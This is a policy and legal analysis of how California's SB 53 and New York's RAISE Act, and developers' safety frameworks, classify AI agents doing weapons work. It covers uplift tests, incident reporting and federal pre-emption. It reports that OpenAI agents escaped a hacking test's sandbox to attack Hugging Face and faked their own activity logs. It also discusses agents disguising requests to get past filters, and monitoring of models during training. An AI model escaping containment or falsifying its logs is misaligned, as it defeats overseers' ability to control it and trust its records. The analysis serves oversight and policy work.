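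Most companies had chosen their categories before either law existed. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and dates the first policy to September 2023. The policies change often. METR lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced five times. The 2025 versions it lists for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may also be out of date.

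| Document | Agent doing weapons work for a user | Agent that turns to weapons work unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SB 53 compliance framework | CBRN | Probably loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN, for chemical and biological weapons only | Usually neither |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, and loss of control if the agent also kills people unsupervised | Loss of control, and CBRN if it could make a biological weapon from start to finish |
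| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | CBRN, for chemical and biological weapons only | CBRN, if it could make a biological weapon from start to finish |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | CBRN | Loss of control, on an exploratory basis |
| Meta, 2025 framework | CBRN, for chemical and biological weapons only | Neither |
| xAI, 2025 framework | CBRN, as a form of malicious use | Loss of control |

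### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has separate documents for legal compliance and its own policy. It published the compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. That made it the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control", and sets capability tiers for them.

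An agent that builds a chemical weapon for its user falls under CBRN because the case involves no sabotage or loss of control. An agent that defrauds strangers while its user is away is harder to classify. The autonomous-conduct provision covers it if the losses are large enough, but the announcement mentions no category for ordinary crime.

The voluntary document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" for much worse harms, such as existential threats. A footnote leaves SB 53's definition to "separate compliance frameworks". The policy still matters here because Anthropic uses its thresholds when it reports on new models. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons:

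- **CB-1, known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2, novel weapons.** The model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The policy imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

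Both thresholds concern what people can achieve with the model, so they apply whether the model explains a step or carries it out. "Obtain" also covers buying a finished weapon, which may fall outside the statutes' "creation or release". The word "substitute" in CB-2 fits an agent particularly well, because an agent that does a specialist's job replaces her more completely than a model that only answers questions. The policy has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, although the compliance framework covers them.

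Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers misaligned AI, meaning models whose behaviour departs from what people intended. It applies to models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It doesn't cover a model that obeys someone making a weapon. It also wouldn't cover most agents that made a weapon unasked, because Anthropic expects it to apply in the near term mainly to models inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research that mentions weapons development, but for now it evaluates only AI research under that threshold.

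### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its compliance with the EU code. It uses the code's four categories (cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control), so OpenAI had to fit the state laws' three provisions into them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, uses the same four categories.

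OpenAI's framework splits the autonomous-conduct provision between two categories. It puts cyberattacks under cyber offence, which has no condition about human oversight, so the framework covers the supervised attacks that the state laws leave out. It puts murder, assault, extortion and theft under loss of control, together with a model's evasion of its developer or user.

The four crimes fit that category poorly, because OpenAI, like the EU code, defines loss of control by whether people can still direct, change or shut down a model. A thief who sends an agent to steal and leaves it unsupervised can usually still shut it down, and the agent is doing what he wants. The category covers the theft because OpenAI lists the crime by name, but the category's tiers don't address it. They rank models by how well they complete complex projects, how well they deceive people and how reliably they avoid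 monitoring. A model could rank low on deception and still commit crimes whenever a user asked.

The CBRN category is broader than the assistance provision. Like the EU code's, it covers design and acquisition through use, and it includes accidents. OpenAI divides it into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier gives minimal or minor uplift, or lowers barriers for experts. A model in the middle tier gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's example of that help is information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", the closest the framework comes to defining "expert-level".

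A model reaches the top tier of OpenAI's CBRN category if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to tools and equipment and complete the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention". The category therefore includes a weapons agent that works entirely alone. This does not support reading the assistance provision to cover unsupervised agents, because OpenAI cannot have been interpreting the statute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which uses the same wording, is dated three months before the July draft of SB 53 set out the provision.

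Some weapons work does not fit clearly into any tier. The wording about tools covers only biological threats, so a model that made a known chemical weapon on its own would not reach the top tier. OpenAI has no tiers for nuclear and radiological weapons, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. An agent that did nine-tenths of a project and left the rest to its user would not meet the condition about human intervention, but it could still be in the middle tier if the user was a novice. If the user was an expert who could have managed without it, the lowest tier fits best, although the assistance provision applies to expert-level help whoever receives it.

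OpenAI also misstates the harm threshold as "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas the laws count serious injuries too. The figure follows the word "including", so OpenAI may not mean it as a limit, but an employee who applied it literally would leave out a chemical release that killed ten people and seriously injured 500.

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses for its own decisions, sets a much higher bar, covering the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets thresholds named High and Critical for its tracked categories, which include biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI studies its research categories without setting such thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological threats and "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A company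 can therefore have a detailed threshold for weapons assistance but only a research plan for the conduct that the autonomous-conduct provision covers.

That may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described two developments in August 2026 that had shown the growing risk: the Hugging Face attack, and evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On the same day, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

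### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a CBRN threshold based on the uplift a model gives to people with low or medium resources. Separate thresholds, labeled exploratory by the company, cover models that can reason about their own situation well enough to undermine human control. An agent that obeys a weapon-maker could meet only the CBRN threshold, because its user controls it throughout.

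Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but has no category for loss of control. Its highest threshold applies when a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed threat scenarios. An agent's work for a user could meet this threshold. But "uniquely enable" is much harder to satisfy than the statutes' "materially contribute", because an agent that only makes a project cheaper or faster would not qualify.

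xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 divides risks into malicious use and loss of control, and gives a numerical criterion for each. For malicious use, the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control, it should give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. An agent doing weapons work for a user comes under malicious use, but a count of answered questions reveals little about an agent that has accepted a task and is carrying it out. The honesty test has a similar weakness, because an agent can commit a theft and report it truthfully.

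### Tests of advice

Most published test results in biology concern the advice models give. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, better than 94 percent of the experts. If "expert-level" refers to the quality of the help, a model reached that level on this test more than a year ago.

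A good answer helps only if the person receiving it can use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models helped novices do work in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented a virology workflow, and the main outcome was how many completed the core of that workflow.

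In the AI group, 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. That is about four people against five, so the difference means very little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Compared with the internet alone, AI could therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

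The trial is good evidence that knowledge scores overstate what novices can do. It is weaker evidence that models give novices no useful help, because so few people in either group finished that the main outcome could have shown only a very large effect. The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

More importantly for agents, the participants did the laboratory work themselves, with advice from the models. The trial therefore measured the kind of help that everyone agrees the assistance provision covers, not what happens when a model takes over some of the steps.

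### Tests of planning

In a planning test, participants plan a whole project instead of answering one question. Anthropic reported one in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document published with the model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Graders gave the internet-only group an average score of 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 an average of 63 percent.

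This comes closer to an agent's work, because a project can fail through bad sequencing even if every fact is right. But the result was still a written plan. Graders can judge whether a plan looks feasible, but they can't see what its author would do when a supplier didn't reply or an experiment failed. An agent on a long assignment spends much of its time on such problems. The trial also measured a person planning with a model's help, which may differ from what the model would plan alone.

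Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. That fits the statutes' public-information exclusion fairly well, because other models don't count as public sources. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold uses the best AI models of 2023. Information that those models would already have provided is no advance under that test, but the statutes would still count it if no public source had it. The practical difference is probably small, because the 2023 models were much weaker, but it would grow if a company moved its baseline forward every year.

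### Tests of action

Testing an agent's actions requires checking what its tool calls accomplish. Biology has fewer tests of this kind than tests of knowledge, and they mostly take place on a computer. BixBench, which FutureHouse and ScienceMachine released in March 2025, gave agents real biological data and software and asked them nearly 300 questions that required analyzing the data. The best model answered 17 percent correctly without multiple-choice options, but models have improved greatly at this sort of work since. SecureBio's ABC-Bench, also from 2025, is closer to laboratory work and includes tasks in which an agent writes code to control a laboratory robot.

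The most ambitious published example of a model directing laboratory work comes from protein production rather than weapons testing. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to reduce the cost of making a protein. Over six rounds covering more than 36,000 reactions, the model designed the experiments, using each round's results to plan the next, and reduced the cost by 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded materials.

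That experiment shows that a model can run a long cycle of physical experiments when someone gives it suitable equipment. It does not show that the model could make a weapon, because the task was narrow, the laboratory was expensive and the staff wanted it to succeed. A weapon-maker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. Still, the experiment tested whether the model responds sensibly when its own experiments fail, which no questionnaire can do.

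Tests of cyberattacks are much further ahead, because the model's working environment and its target are both computers. A tester can build a copy of a company's network, tell an agent to break in and see whether it succeeds. METR's template suggests a threshold at which a model can, half the time, solve hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

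Even with this wording, the threshold measures something different from what the autonomous-conduct provision covers. Meeting it shows only that Astra doesn't need close guidance. A person may leave the individual steps to a model and still approve the main decisions, as the operators did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

What a model can do also differs from what it will do unasked. The hacking challenge that OpenAI set its models before the Hugging Face attack tested their ability. The models left the test environment, which revealed behaviour that the test was not meant to measure.

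### What system cards report

Developers combine these tests with interviews, expert reviews and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and then judge whether the model has crossed each threshold. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment" and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, its first model designated High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

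Anthropic distinguishes between known and novel weapons in its determinations. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, reports that the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and that the model could give specific information that saved "even experts substantial time". In response to CB-1, Anthropic maintains filters that block dangerous requests and outputs, restricts exemptions to trusted users, and keeps looking for ways that people could bypass its safeguards.

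The CB-2 determination is less straightforward, because Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before applying it. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic (2026) said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". A model met the earlier threshold if it could significantly help teams such as "moderately resourced expert-backed" ones, whereas it must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic called this a clarification and not a substantive revision.

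Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements are consistent under the new wording, since a model can speed up a good team considerably without replacing its best scientist. They would have been harder to reconcile under the old wording, which was about significant help. The change raised the amount of expertise the model must supply, though Anthropic could fairly argue that both versions concern weapons with far worse effects than known ones, and that helping a team is not enough unless the help makes such a weapon possible.

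The CB-1 finding is more relevant to SB 53 than the CB-2 finding, because a weapon can kill more than 50 people without being novel or as deadly as a pandemic. Without its safeguards, a model that has probably crossed CB-1 can give help very much like the kind the assistance provision describes. Anthropic could still conclude that the remaining risk is not "foreseeable and material" if the safeguards work well. But a statement that a model is below CB-2 does not establish that it poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53, and a reader could easily mistake it for that assurance.

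### How far the tests measure action

Current tests measure advice well, planning fairly well and action in biology poorly. Developers have little published evidence about how an agent would perform over weeks on a weapons project, with purchases, delays and failed experiments. No published test appears to cover such a project from beginning to end.

The main reason testers don't run a complete test is that it would require an agent to make a weapon, which would be dangerous and, in California, probably a crime for whoever ran it. They have to use harmless substitutes, and each substitute removes something that makes the real project difficult. For example, an agent that orders ordinary laboratory supplies doesn't have to deal with a suspicious supplier. Results on substitutes could therefore make a model look more capable than it is, but they could also make it look less capable if testers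 give it worse tools or less time than a determined user would. OpenAI accounts for possible underestimates by treating its test results as a lower bound on capability.

Developers could learn more, without working on weapons, by testing whether an agent can run a long, harmless project that needs the same general skills, such as dividing up work, finding scarce equipment and recovering from mistakes. Running the test once with a human approving each step and once with nobody watching would show how much the project depends on supervision. METR's template supports something like this by suggesting that developers evaluate a model again before giving it new tools, and by listing "lack of oversight" among the conditions to consider.

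Monitoring provides a different kind of evidence because it covers what models actually do. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Constantin reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to OpenAI underestimating the model. The company now requires automated classifiers to check the activity of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from the results of their actions. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything concerning, and this monitoring requires roughly 20 percent more computing.

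Half an hour would be early enough to interrupt a weapons project that takes weeks, but not a theft that takes five minutes. Monitoring also works only where the developer can see the activity. If a user downloads a model and runs it on his own computers, the developer must rely on the tests it ran before release, and those tests are weakest at measuring what the model can do by itself.

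## What depends on which provision applies

Neither law sets a separate duty, deadline or penalty for any of the three provisions. A developer whose model could help someone make a nerve agent has the same obligations as one whose model could rob banks without human supervision. But most of the laws' requirements apply only to risks that fall under at least one provision.

### What coverage requires

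AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten topics for a large developer's frontier AI framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. New York lists the same ten topics but requires slightly more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

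If an unsupervised agent's weapons work counts as a catastrophic risk, the developer has to set thresholds for it, choose safeguards, and review both before releasing a model. If the work falls outside the definition, the developer may leave it out of the framework.

The transparency report that every frontier developer publishes with a new model must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Separately, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must agree to it. The confidential summaries would not cover a customer's agent, because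 a customer's use is not internal.

Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Suppose a developer decides that an agent working alone does not "assist" anyone, and so announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk. If a court later reads the assistance provision more broadly, the announcement will have been wrong. The exception would probably protect the developer if the question was still open when it made the announcement, but the protection would be weaker if the developer knew that its lawyers doubted the narrow reading.

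California also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these things, so she does not have to be right about the meaning of "assistance". This part of SB 53 refers to foundation models, while the rest of the law refers to frontier models, so it also covers a developer's smaller models.

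The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects some of the same disclosures. The state's Attorney General published an alert in September 2026 urging AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

### When a company's own categories matter

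A large developer violates both laws if it fails to comply with its own framework, so the categories it chooses can have legal effects beyond those of the three provisions. If the framework treats an agent's weapons work as a CBRN risk, the developer has to apply the safeguards it promised for CBRN risks, such as filters on dangerous requests. If the work is treated as loss of control instead, the promised safeguards may be mainly monitoring.

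A framework can also cover more than the statutes do. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks that a human supervises, which the statutory definition of catastrophic risk excludes. If OpenAI promised a safeguard against these attacks and did not apply it, California's Attorney General could argue that the company had violated its framework. OpenAI could reply that both laws define a frontier AI framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so anything else in the document is voluntary. This argument has some merit, but it would be awkward for a company to claim that part of its published safety policy was not binding.

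In both California and New York, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A judge might well treat silence about a weapons risk as worse than silence about a theft risk, but neither law requires that.

### Deadlines and penalties

The two states differ more in their procedures than in their definitions.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
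| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Required of large developers and renewed at least every two years; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
| Clause on other people's responsibility | None | Developers may argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible |

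New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and the period can start earlier. The National Law Review advises companies not to assume that they can wait for an investigation to finish. This could matter in a weapons case where the facts are clear but the law is not, such as one where an agent made a weapon alone and its principal released it. The developer would have three days to decide whether the agent had "assisted" the principal. Reporting would be the cautious choice, since both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws.

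The reporting requirements come closest to making a developer identify which provision applies. Both states' reporting systems must collect the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a developer reporting a mass poisoning would naturally name one of the three provisions. The consequences would be the same if it named two or only described the facts.

In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers face them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no corresponding penalty if they don't. The sums are also modest, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company earning $500 million, the minimum for a large developer.

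New York's clause on other people's responsibility would do little to shield a developer from the RAISE Act's penalties if a customer built a weapon, because the act penalises failures to publish, report truthfully and follow the framework, whoever caused the harm. A developer that reported the customer's attack a month late could not excuse the delay by blaming the customer. The clause would help more if victims sued, though they would have to use other laws because the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue. California has no equivalent clause, but nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from arguing that someone else was responsible.

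### An agent caught midway through a weapons task

Coverage by a provision is enough to bring a risk into a developer's assessments, but it is usually not enough to require an incident report. Suppose a developer's monitoring team discovers that a customer's agent has spent two weeks on a chemical weapon. The agent has planned the work and ordered some of the materials, and nobody has been hurt. The assistance provision plainly covers this risk. Both laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and the discovery has to fit one of them:

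- **Theft of or tampering with model weights, causing death or injury.** Nobody has touched the weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.** There has been no harm yet.
- **Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury.** The agent is doing what its user wants, and again nobody is hurt.
- **Deception of the developer.** This kind requires no injury, but the model must have used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

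The developer would therefore have to report the discovery only if the agent had deceived it, perhaps by disguising its requests to get past a filter. Deceiving the customer would not count. An agent that worked openly for a weapon-maker would create no duty to report, even if its work was nearly finished.

The 24-hour rule does not apply to an almost completed weapon, although that seems to be exactly the kind of emergency it was written for. The rule covers only a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and in this case the event is not a critical safety incident. A small accident would make the answer less certain. If a leak in the workshop injured two people, a lawyer could argue that the injuries were harm from a catastrophic risk that had begun to materialize. The developer would reply that the risk in question is one of mass harm, which has not occurred.

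In practice most developers would close the account and call the police, and they would have to consider the discovery when assessing the risks of their next model. But if they must report to the state only after an actual injury, officials may not learn of a weapons project until after the attack. Officials cannot usefully read a report of every suspicious customer, and many apparent weapons projects would turn out to be fiction, research or fantasy, but those are reasons to limit the duty to serious cases.

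### The Hugging Face attack

California has had one prominent chance to apply these rules, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, but incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out a voluntary one. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that the company told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement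 and other authorities.

Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three kinds of incident that require harm, but less obviously right for deception. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED suggested when it explained the result partly by saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like a deceptive technique that interferes with monitoring.

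OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, so the false logs may not have been aimed at the company's oversight. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could argue that an attack with limited damage does not. Both arguments are reasonable, and Arnold and Llerena also thought that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Still, the question needed more analysis than a one-sentence answer at a hearing, and Cal OES does not appear to have published any.

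New York's law, had it been in force, would probably not have required a report either, because it covers the same four kinds of incident as California's. Its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that must be reported.

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal concerns models that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but not the agent caught halfway through making a chemical weapon, unless that agent had also broken into someone's systems.

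### Guidance and enforcement so far

The states have published instructions for filing reports but very little on what the definition means. Cal OES's report submission page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal and restates parts of the statute, but does not explain "expert-level assistance" or "meaningful human oversight".

New York's equivalent is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. In its guidance, the department tells large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and to file their internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The guidance covers when the 72-hour clock starts but does not appear to interpret the three provisions.

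DIGIT is also new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed in September 2026 as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The Paypers reported that a research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The reviewers may have to make the first practical decisions about where weapons agents belong, since they will have to consider whether a framework that omits such agents is complete.

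California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Attorney General Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on nuisance law instead. More broadly, Legal 500 observes that states responding to intrusions by AI agents have generally relied on consumer protection law, which does not clarify the definition.

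The Attorney General's new AI unit will lead enforcement in New York once the RAISE Act takes effect. The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will also provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

### Who can clarify the definition

No California agency has a clear power to interpret "catastrophic risk". The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the terms that determine whom the law applies to. Cal OES can make regulations only to designate federal reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own.

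That leaves the courts and the Legislature. SB 53 provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which could matter a great deal. A California court unsure whether an agent "assists" someone when it does all the work would have a reason to choose the broader meaning. The instruction would help less with "no meaningful" oversight, because the drafters deliberately narrowed that phrase. New York's act has no such instruction.

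In New York, DIGIT could issue a rule explaining what counts as expert-level help or how closely a human must watch an agent. The act's rulemaking section also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, so it might be able to require reports of weapons projects caught before anyone is hurt, without changing the definition. A developer would object that the legislature had already decided which incidents to report, and the office would reply that "additional" must mean something beyond that list. DIGIT can also recommend changes to the act in its yearly reports, starting in 2028.

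California's law may change sooner. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. They include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

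None of these accounts mentions a change to the definition of catastrophic risk. But if the state sets its own standards, the choice between provisions could begin to matter, because testing whether a model gives dangerous advice is very different from testing what it does unsupervised. Officials would have to decide which test a weapons agent must pass.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it is pre-empted. As of early December 2026, no federal statute has pre-empted either act. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

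The Trump administration has tried other routes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. The commission argues that federal regulatory schemes override state AI laws that conflict with them. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI act, and the case might have tested part of this dispute, but the state replaced the act before any ruling.

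Congress could settle the matter by statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced on 23 July 2026, states could not add "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in three areas: disclosing risks, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do, although one could argue from the word "new" that existing duties would survive.

Representative Trahan has since proposed a weaker form of pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under her outline of 19 November, state laws more protective than the federal law would stay in force. She has not released the full text. Her Republican co-sponsor, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

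Under that approach, the definition of catastrophic risk could decide which law applies, since someone would have to judge whether a state's law was "more protective". Suppose Congress covered expert help with supervised cyberattacks but gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's law would then have a stricter deadline but a narrower definition of risk. If a court compared the laws as a whole, New York might keep all of its act or lose all of it, but if the court compared them duty by duty, New York might keep its 72-hour deadline and have to use the federal definition.
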